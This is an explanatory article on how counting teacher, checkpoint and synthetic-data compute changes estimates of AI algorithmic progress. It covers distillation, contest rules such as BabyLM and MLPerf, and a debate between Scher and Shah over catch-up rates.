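# Counting teacher, pretraining and external-data compute when comparing the efficiency of AI models

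## Comparing the compute needed to reach a fixed score

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on some task. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a large language model can take 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

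A newer model can beat an older one because its developer used more compute or got more out of each FLOP. The latter gain is called algorithmic progress, and researchers usually measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. OpenAI, where both worked, compared the effect to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year.

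Many of the newer models, though, learn from a larger model, start from the saved weights of an earlier run, or train on extra or machine-generated data. Producing those larger models, weights and data usually took compute too. Final-run compute covers only the training run that produced the model under comparison. Upstream compute is the compute used before or outside that run to train a teacher or base model, or to generate or label data. Researchers disagree about whether to count upstream compute, and counting it can turn a hundredfold efficiency gain into a loss.

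### From a target score to a halving time

The researcher picks a target benchmark score, usually one set by an older model, and lists the release date and training compute of every later model that matched or beat it. The researcher then removes any model that needed more compute than an earlier one on the list. The remaining models form a series of records, each reaching the target with less compute than the last. When their compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, the records fall roughly along a line, and the slope of that line is the rate of progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

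The slope is easiest to read as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed to reach the target falls by half. With only two models to compare, the formula is

halving time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(old compute ÷ new compute)

An eightfold fall over 24 months is three halvings, so the halving time is eight months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found about the same halving time for language models between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

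Each model's compute figure is an estimate. For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it. For language models, training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a paper on small language models, puts the compute for running a model over text at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and for running it forwards and then backwards, as training requires, at about 6. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

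The method also has weaknesses unrelated to upstream compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the choice of target score alone can change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer algorithms look unimpressive, but they might need arbitrarily large amounts to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. There are also few records to compare, and a single pair can give absurd results. In an example from Epoch AI's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute, which implies a yearly gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

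Some researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once instead of drawing a line through the records. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model's capability depends on the logarithm of its training compute plus a term for the quality of its algorithms. At fixed compute, capability rose by about 0.297 units a year, and each unit of (natural) log compute was worth about 0.168 units. Dividing the first number by the second and taking the exponential gives a fall in required compute of about 6 times a year. Using more models makes the estimate less sensitive to noise in any one of them, but the method assumes a particular curve. It also takes one compute figure per model as input, and somebody has to decide what that figure includes.

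### What the help consists of, and who pays for it

Distillation in its original sense means training one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training shows the student only which token came next, whereas distillation shows it the probabilities the teacher gave to all of them. With a strong teacher, this can produce more capability per student FLOP than ordinary training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations for why distillation works and notes that there is no consensus.

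Training a student to imitate a teacher's probabilities also takes compute to train the teacher and to run it over the student's training text. By the rule that running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6, running a teacher three times the student's size over the text takes as much compute as training the student on it. Developers can save compute on repeat runs by storing the teacher's outputs. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, ran a teacher of 32 billion parameters over their data and kept the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position, which later students could reuse. The student's developer normally supplies the compute for running the teacher, and often supplied it for training the teacher as well, because the method needs probabilities that an outside customer may never see.

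Training on text or labels that a teacher produced needs no such access. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if a person had written them. Strictly speaking this is not distillation, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, but most people now use the word for both. The result is synthetic data, a term that also covers text a model has rewritten or labelled. Generating it can be very cheap next to training the teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, some 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so at 2 FLOP per parameter those tokens took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own training took 4 × 10²⁴, more than ten thousand times as much. (The generation figure is a floor, since it leaves out any answers that DeepSeek produced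 and threw away.)

DeepSeek paid for both the teacher and the text. An outside developer who buys a teacher's answers pays for generating them through the price per query, while the teacher's owner and its other customers pay most of the training cost. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, puts the cost of one existing method at about $0.52 per training example, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the teacher. The buyer usually has no way of knowing how many FLOP that price covers.

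Fine-tuning a pretrained checkpoint means loading the saved weights of an earlier run and training further from there. The upstream compute is all the compute used in that earlier run, which is often far more than the fine-tuning uses. It may have been supplied by the same company or, if the weights are free to download, by their publisher. A model can have upstream compute from both a teacher and a checkpoint. DeepSeek's smaller models learned from R1 but started as checkpoints from Qwen2.5, a model family that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and released. The FLOP count of the fine-tuning run includes neither the compute DeepSeek used for the teacher nor the compute Alibaba used for the checkpoint.

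Outside data is any training material beyond what the older model had, such as extra photographs for an image classifier. Producing it may take almost no compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, observe that machine-made data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-made data is expensive but takes none. The developer may pay annotators, or may collect material from the web that was written for other purposes. Spending on such work is large. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI's account of the data business. The compute used to train on the extra data is counted in the final run, or in the pretraining run if the data was used there, but a FLOP count misses the value of having the data.

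### A formula for the total

The costs that do come in FLOP fit into one sum:

total compute = final run + data generation or labelling + (upstream training compute ÷ number of models sharing it)

"Upstream training compute" is the compute used by the runs that produced the teacher or the checkpoint. Dividing it among all the models that benefit gives amortised compute, as a firm spreads the price of a machine over the goods it makes. Every counting rule is a choice of which of these terms to include or how many models to divide by.

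Published formulas differ in whether they count the compute used to train the teacher. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* adds up student training, teacher scoring and text generation, but not teacher training. Busbridge and colleagues add up the compute for training the student, running the teacher over the student's data and training the teacher, and multiply each of the two teacher terms by its own weight between 0 and 1. Setting both weights to 0 leaves out the teacher's compute, while setting both to 1 counts all of it, as when a developer trains a teacher for a single student. Counting only the compute for running the teacher suits a teacher that already exists or that the developer will also serve to customers. Counting only the compute for training it suits a developer who stores the teacher's outputs and reuses them many times. Setting the training weight to 1/*n*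 gives the same result as sharing the teacher among *n* students in the formula above.

Several students can also share the compute used to generate data. Lambert and Luccioni, who measured energy instead of FLOP, found that the teacher's contribution to the average energy use per student shrinks as 1/*N* when *N* students train on the same stored outputs. They counted only the energy used to run the teacher, not to train it.

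### An invented example

Suppose an old model, trained from scratch, needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a target score. Two years later, a student model reaches the same score after a final training run of 10²² FLOP. Its teacher took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and generating the student's data took 2 × 10²² FLOP.

| What counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Reduction against the old model | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
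| Final run only | 1 × 10²² | 100× | 3.6 months |
| Final run and data generation | 3 × 10²² | 33× | 4.7 months |
| The same, plus a teacher shared among 100 students | 8 × 10²² | 12.5× | 6.6 months |
| The same, plus the whole teacher | 5.03 × 10²⁴ | 0.2× | None: compute rose fivefold |

The student is the same in every row. If only the final run is counted, the field seems to have become ten times more efficient each year. If the teacher's full compute is also counted, the field became less efficient, because reaching the old score took five times as much compute as before.

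Adding the data generation makes a modest difference, which shrinks if the data is reused. If ten students trained on the same data, the first two terms would come to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and the reduction would be 83×. Adding the teacher has a much larger effect. For the student to use less compute than the old model, its share of the teacher must be below 10²⁴ − 3 × 10²², or 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing the teacher's 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that gives a little over five, so at least six students must share it. With exactly six, the reduction is only 1.16× and the halving time is more than nine years. The teacher's share is larger than the rest of the student's total until 167 students share it.

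That makes the divisor hard to rely on. When a student is released, nobody knows how many more will follow it, so a model's measured efficiency could improve years later because other people reused its teacher. A teacher may also serve customers, and the formula has no obvious rule for splitting its compute between them and its students. The old model's figure needs the same treatment. The old model in this example had no upstream compute, but a real one might, and counting upstream compute only for the newer model would bias the comparison.

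### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The student in the example repeats something that an older model could already do. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, uses "catch-up" to mean the fall in compute needed to repeat an existing capability. Catch-up is fairly simple to measure from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute.

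Frontier progress is the gain that better algorithms bring to the most capable models, for which no stronger teacher exists. Hernandez and Brown call it effective compute, meaning how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than it would have been to scale up the models of 2012 until they were equally capable. Nobody scaled up the 2012 models that way, so researchers train models of several sizes with the old methods and extrapolate, which is less reliable than reading figures from records.

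Teachers and synthetic data mainly help developers catch up to the frontier faster. A footnote in Epoch AI's essay on software progress explains why: if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets a smaller run reach the same level, but it does not let the next run of 10²⁵ FLOP surpass that level. *SERA* makes a similar point about coding agents. The teacher's ability largely caps the student's, so labs at the frontier may need other methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. These limits are not absolute. Busbridge and colleagues trained some students that predicted text better than their teachers, and Epoch AI's essay says there is some chance that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, learned in part from the larger GPT-4.5.

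Someone asking how soon a capability will spread to developers with small budgets needs the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* warns of one such case, in which a dangerous model might one day need so little compute to train that the run falls below a government's monitoring threshold. Someone forecasting how far the leading labs will get on a given budget needs the frontier rate, and a hundredfold saving that depended on a stronger teacher is poor evidence for that rate.

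Researchers who compare models at a fixed score can count compute in one of four ways. They can compare only models trained without earlier models or extra data, which leaves no upstream compute to count. They can include every model but count only the run that produced it. They can add all or part of the compute used to produce teachers, checkpoints and generated data. Or they can treat outside data as a separate input, alongside compute and algorithms, without converting it into FLOP.

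## The view that only models trained from scratch should be compared

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it uses nothing from an earlier training run. If a researcher compares only such models, all trained on the same data, upstream compute does not differ between them. Any drop in the compute needed to reach a target performance can then only come from better methods, such as a network design that does more with each operation or a training procedure that needs fewer passes through the data.

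The rule also treats old and new models alike, without requiring anyone to trace upstream compute through old papers. It is useful to people who care about frontier progress, because a gain made without teachers or checkpoints might also help at the frontier.

### AlexNet's score on ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown made the first well-known measurement of this kind. They used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million for training, and set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of an AlexNet they had trained themselves. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

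In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks", Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of 15 networks from scratch with nearly the same settings, instead of relying on compute figures from the original papers. They recorded how many passes through ImageNet each network needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet's creators supplied the numbers for that network, the sixteenth. The table shows the networks that set a new record.

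| Network | Year | Passes to reach the target | Billion FLOP to process one image | Reduction against AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

Each training pass used the same 1.28 million images for every network, so total training compute is proportional to the number of passes times the compute per image, the two middle columns. This product fell from 90 × 0.77 for AlexNet to 4 × 0.39 for EfficientNet, a 44-fold reduction, or a halving time of 16 months. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but much less in total, because it needed so few passes. Some newer networks, including VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than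 AlexNet to reach its score.

Even when networks were trained on the same data from the same kind of start, measuring their efficiency required judgement. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the usual recipe cut it tenfold after 30 passes through the data. Many networks reached the target at exactly pass 31. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which often improved the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after only 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the 44× would have been 30×. Raising the target to 92.9%, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, gave a halving time of 17 months, which was close to the first result. Erdil and Besiroglu later found much larger differences between targets.

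Architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs and keeps the best, is a more awkward problem for the rule. EfficientNet's creators credited much of its performance to such a search, which uses compute before the final run begins. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final run and listed this among their main limitations, noting that such searches widen the gap between the final run and total compute. EfficientNet uses no other model's weights or labels, but its design took compute to find. Without EfficientNet, the record stops at 25×.

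OpenAI also kept a public list of these records and invited others to add to it. The rules, in *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, allow only ImageNet as training data for the image benchmark. Entrants may not use other images or captions written by people, though they may alter the ImageNet images automatically. The rules do not mention teachers, so as written they would let a team train a huge network on ImageNet, use it to relabel the same images, and enter a small student trained on the new labels.

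OpenAI placed no restrictions on training data for translation. The translation gain was also larger. In 2017 the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute. OpenAI lists this gain alongside the one for images, but only the image gain is guaranteed to involve no extra data.

### A looser version for language models

Ho and colleagues did for language models roughly what Hernandez and Brown had done for images. They found a halving time of about eight months, or a fall of a little under 3× a year. Retraining everything would have been impractical, so they gathered published results for more than 400 models and evaluated 25 models themselves. About 230 had enough information to use. The score was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on text from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank collection.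 They fitted a curve relating perplexity to the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and allowed each parameter and token to contribute more each year.

They left out models that had learned from a teacher, compressed models, models that look up stored text while they run, and models whose design came from architecture search. They did this for a statistical reason, expecting such models to follow a different curve, since a teacher can change the best balance between parameters and data. But the filter also excludes models that relied on several kinds of upstream compute. It is stricter than Hernandez and Brown's in one respect, because it would have excluded EfficientNet, whose design came from architecture search.

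In other respects it is much looser than a from-scratch rule, because Ho and colleagues kept fine-tuned models and generally added the data from the earlier pretraining run to the data from the fine-tuning. Counting the earlier data is easy when the starting checkpoint is an earlier version of the same model and its creators have published the size of the dataset.

They did not hold the data fixed either. Early models in the collection often trained only on the text that came with the benchmark, while later ones generally trained on a much larger body of outside text first. Ho and colleagues expected this to have little effect on their estimate, because most of the models are of the later kind. They do cite an example of how large the effect of data can be in a single case. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, while keeping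 the total amount of data the same, cut its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.27 to 5.59. By their own estimate a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by around 10%, so the better mix was worth nearly four years. (It helped that the test was also Wikipedia text.)

Their method cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data, as they acknowledge. The 3× covers both, so it is probably too high as an estimate of the effect of methods alone. They also measured data by the size of the dataset, ignoring repeated passes. Counting the repeats in various ways gave central estimates of the halving time between 3.5 and 9.2 months, compared with 8.4 months in the main result.

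*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied a similar filter to more recent models. The team excluded distilled models because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and distillation or large amounts of synthetic data bring in compute from elsewhere. This reason is closer to an accounting argument than the one Ho and colleagues gave. It also applies to models trained on large amounts of synthetic data, but the team mentions removing only distilled ones.

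### How contests handle outside help

Contest organisers have to settle these questions before anyone starts training. The BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person encounters while growing up, or on 10 million in a smaller track. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) required entrants in the two main tracks to train on one fixed dataset. A third track allowed unlimited extra text if a model trained under the same limits had written it. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), any language data used to train a helper model also counted towards the 100 million words.

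This makes the contest a closed system. *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) allows an entrant, for example, to train two models on half of the words, have them write more text, and train a final model on the original words plus the new ones. The new text adds no outside data, because the models that wrote it were trained only on words the entrant had already counted. That call also let entrants choose their own texts for the first time, so that they could study data quality. From then on, entrants had the same limit on the amount of data but could train on different texts.

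The organisers have since allowed outside models. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) added a track in which an existing language model could act as a teacher. The teacher's text counted towards the student's word limit, and the student could not see the teacher's weights or output probabilities, but the organisers did not restrict how the teacher had been trained. In one of their own baselines, Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model trained on far more text than any entrant could use, corrected sentences written by a small student. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) extends this permission to the main tracks. Entrants who use only the teacher's text count only that text, but those who want to imitate its output probabilities must count every word the teacher trained on, which in practice excludes any large commercial model. The rules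 are not entirely consistent, since the FAQ in the same document still says that the training data of any helper model counts.

So far the teachers seem to have helped little. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in the 2025 teacher track outperformed the models in the main track, although there were too few entries to justify keeping the track separate. Text from a strong model may not help much when the student can read only 100 million words. The result is weak evidence about ordinary distillation, where the developer can generate as much text as it likes.

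BabyLM measures how much a model learns from a given number of words, and a model can learn more from each word by using more compute. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more compute tended to score higher. The organisers responded by limiting the total number of words a model sees, repeats included, to a billion in the larger track. They chose not to limit FLOP, partly because FLOP are harder to count than words and the requirement might deter entrants. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the contest is useful for studying limited data for this reason. But a BabyLM winner does not necessarily take less compute to train than the entries it beats, so its score cannot be read as algorithmic progress in the sense of compute saved.

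MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, times how long computer systems take to train a model to a set standard. Its Closed division is meant to compare hardware and software "apples-to-apples", according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. In 2025 MLCommons added a test based on pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (MLCommons, 2025). According to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training*, entrants load a pretrained checkpoint instead of starting from scratch. They then resume training with a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so the checkpoint has to adapt to a new distribution of tokens.

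Later that year MLCommons replaced the older language model BERT with a much smaller test, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a single machine, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). MLCommons notes that this test starts from random weights, unlike many of its other training tests. The difference is understandable, since hardly any entrant could afford to pretrain a model with 405 billion parameters from scratch just to measure a computer's speed.

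Giving every entrant the same checkpoint is fair because it helps them all equally, but this applies only within the contest. The time on the 405B test leaves out the compute Meta used to produce the checkpoint, so it can't be used to work out what it takes to train such a model, or to compare it with an older model that started without a checkpoint.

### The cost of leaving models out

Distillation and starting from a checkpoint are both training methods, so a researcher who compares only models trained from scratch will miss any improvement in how well people use them. A distilled student saves compute partly because someone else already used it, which is a reason to exclude the student, but excluding it also leaves out any real improvement in distillation.

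Comparing only models trained from scratch also requires knowing what each model inherited. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* needed families of models trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them four-model families from Meta's Llama series. The newest, Llama 3.1, implied much faster algorithmic progress than the other two. Distillation could produce that pattern, because a small model with a strong teacher scores higher than its own compute would suggest. The team wrote that the smaller Llama 3.1 models were not distilled, as far as it knew, and that it had no other explanation for the pattern.

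## The view that only the final training run should count

Developers used earlier models to train many recent language models, so a researcher who compares only models trained from scratch has to leave these out. Counting only each model's final run would let the researcher include every model. The student in the invented example would then count as 10²² FLOP, however much compute its teacher required.

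Aaron Scher, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for this view in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up is how quickly other developers can match a capability that an existing model already has. By default, those developers will use that model. They can generate training data with it, train a student to imitate its output probabilities, or have it help with the research and engineering for their next model. Scher therefore calls it "unprincipled" to exclude distilled models when measuring catch-up, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does.

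The same reasoning keeps the teacher's compute out of the total. A follower doesn't have to train the teacher again, so the final run is most of what the follower must be able to afford. (Somebody does have to run the teacher to produce the data, so a strict final-run count leaves out some of what catching up takes.)

Counting only the final run is also more practical because researchers don't need to know whether a model was distilled. Developers often don't disclose this, as the Rosetta Stone team acknowledged. According to Scher, the team got similar results in an appendix where it kept the distilled models in.

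### From index scores to 57× a year

Scher took each model's compute figure from Epoch AI's database and its score from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In late 2025 the index was an average of ten benchmarks on subjects such as science, mathematics and coding.

For each index score from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least compute used to reach that score, and took the yearly fall in compute from the line's slope. The table shows the nine scores included in the average.

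| Score level | Models that reached it | Models that set a record | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement. Levels from 50 up got no weight because they covered only a couple of months and had at most two record-setters. The lowest levels got less weight than the middle ones because their lines start at too much compute, which makes the later fall look steeper than it was. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed 5 with a score of 8.3, but nobody has a good estimate of its compute.

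The weighted average of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which is a 57-fold annual fall and a halving time of about two months. The median of all the slopes, including those with no weight, is 16× a year, which is a halving time of about three months. Scher's own estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Ho and colleagues found gains of about 3× a year for models up to 2023, but they measured only pretraining. Scher's scores also include gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Some of the difference between 3× and 57× therefore comes from what the researchers measured rather than how they counted teacher compute.

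The 30,000× in the table for level 45 is extrapolated to a full year from only seven months of data. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and falls about 330-fold by that September. Without level 45, the weighted average would be about 25× instead of 57×.

### A check on two Qwen models

Scher also compared two Alibaba models by hand. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, plus 10% for post-training, that comes to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and each token passes through only about 3.3 billion of them. Tramel, in *synthetic pretraining tracker*, quotes Alibaba's figure of 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen3 family. Applied to the 3.3 billion parameters, the same formula gives 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP,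 an 11-fold reduction.

At 57× a year, an 11-fold fall should take 7.1 months, so the pair is close to the trend. The newer model was also better than the older one when Scher let it reason before answering. The two models were about equally capable before post-training, so the saving doesn't depend on reasoning.

The check is less independent than it looks, because Scher chose these two models partly for being near the record for compute efficiency when they came out and for being likely to differ greatly in compute. The check also can't show where the saving came from. Mixture-of-experts design probably accounts for a good part of it. Scher notes that Qwen3-8B, which lacks that design, took more compute than Qwen3-30B-A3B and scored 28 on the index, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B's 29. But Alibaba already had the Qwen2.5 models when it trained Qwen3, and a final-run count includes no compute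 for any text or labels they contributed.

### How much depends on a few models

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on Scher's post that the results depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believed these models had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match either one would look like a breakthrough. Shah suggested estimating two rates, one for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

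When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of two data points. He preferred the median because outliers affect it less. He also agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up.

Grok 3 is an example of how release order can distort the trend. About a week after its release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same score level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week, and Grok 3 would never have been on the line if Anthropic had released its model first. Removing Grok 3 cuts the yearly fall in compute at level 45 from 30,000× to about 3,300×, which is still not believable.

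Scher tested every level by removing one record-setting model at a time, recalculating the records and refitting the line. At eight of the nine levels in the table, every refit gave a rate of nearly 8× a year or more. At level 10, which had only three record-setters, the rate ranged from almost nothing to a ten-millionfold fall, depending on which model Scher removed.

Errors in the compute figures are harder to deal with, because they mostly bias the result in one direction. The method selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated can set a false record, while one whose compute is overestimated is usually excluded. Scher used figures that Epoch AI labels "Confident", which it considers accurate to within a factor of 3, or "Likely", which it considers accurate to within a factor of 10. An early version of Scher's analysis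 gave rates as high as 200× a year, mainly because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models, which Scher then corrected.

Using only the "Confident" figures lowers the average to 47× and the median to 13×. Using every model with any estimate gives an average of 55×, a median of 70×, and a rate of more than 10¹⁶× a year at level 50. Shah took such numbers as a sign that the method is unreliable. Scher replied that they are a reason to distrust any particular figure, but that even the low end of the range was mostly above 3×. That seems right. The data are good evidence that catch-up is faster than 3× a year, but poor evidence for any specific higher rate.

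Missing models could bias the result either way. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute used for o1, its first reasoning model, so o1 isn't in the data. Scher thinks o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, and perhaps with less compute, which would make that line flatter. Shah expects that such gaps more often make progress look slower than it was.

### Reasoning and practice on the tests

Most of Scher's compute figures cover only pretraining, although the scores also reflect post-training. Scher believes post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of these models. Grok 4 is an exception. If Scher is right, adding post-training would hardly change the rates for 2023 to 2025, but leaving it out will cause larger errors if developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

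Reasoning models raise a different problem because they use more compute every time they answer. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning setting, so a newer model might need less training compute only because it uses more when answering. Scher doesn't consider this a major concern for catastrophic risk, since using a model for a task is usually cheap. In one paper Scher cites, a working cyberattack cost about $24 in model fees. Shah replied that models are still far from being able to do catastrophic things that cheaply, and that running costs do matter for the hardest economically valuable tasks today.

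Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 60 million tokens to answer the index's questions, while Qwen2.5-72B used 8.5 million. Scher estimates that this cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. But at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the newer model's answers took only about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the older one, because it wrote seven times as many tokens but used about 1/22 as many parameters for each. In this pair, the saving in training compute did not lead to more compute in use, even though customers paid more.

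Prices across the whole market suggest slower progress than Scher's training figures. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis Scher cites, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year once they counted how many tokens each model used. For open models alone, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the figure was about 3× a year. Scher treats this as a small reason to lower the estimate, because using a model and training it are separate costs.

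Test scores can also rise for reasons other than ability. Shah pointed out that later models are more likely to have been tuned for well-known benchmarks, and that more test questions leak into training data over time. Either would make a new small model look equal to an older large one when it isn't. Scher accepted both as important limitations. The index also favors newer models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for two years earlier. Scher defends this because people who ask what it will cost to build a good model next year care about next year's tasks.

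Distillation may make the problem worse. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be more narrowly tuned to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. So the models that benefit most from a final-run count are also the ones whose scores are most likely to overstate their abilities. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in September 2026, it tried to make the tests harder to game by doubling the share of private tests, whose questions or answers developers can't see, to 40% of the total weight. Scher's data predate that change.

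### When a developer can't use the teacher

Scher's argument depends on followers being able to use the best existing models, and Scher concedes that they sometimes can't. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, for example. Epoch AI adds that leading labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.

Such restrictions don't always work. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could have yielded 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used when it trained smaller models on R1's answers. Developers can also use teachers whose weights are free to download, which the publisher can't take back, though these usually aren't the strongest models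 available.

A final-run figure therefore measures how fast developers catch up when they have about as much access to strong models as developers had in 2023 to 2025. If access became much harder, a follower would have to train a teacher itself or do without, and a forecast based on those years would overestimate how fast followers catch up. A government that wanted to slow the spread of a capability could restrict access to the strongest models as well as to chips.

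### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by the same date in 2026, the least compute needed to train a model to a score of 65 would be around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah, taking Scher's data at face value, predicted 3 × 10²³, a reduction of about 13-fold, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The two forecasts were closer than Scher and Shah's argument might suggest.

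The date has passed, but the prediction can't be settled as Scher worded it because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the version Scher used. The top score then dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, the best model scored 60. Since version 5.0 in October, none of the ten tests Scher relied on remains in its original form.

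Other sites that copy the index's data show how far its scale has moved. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9, and LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* page lists it at 25.4, presumably because the sites copied different versions of the index. Both pages give the same results for the model on individual tests, such as 79.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

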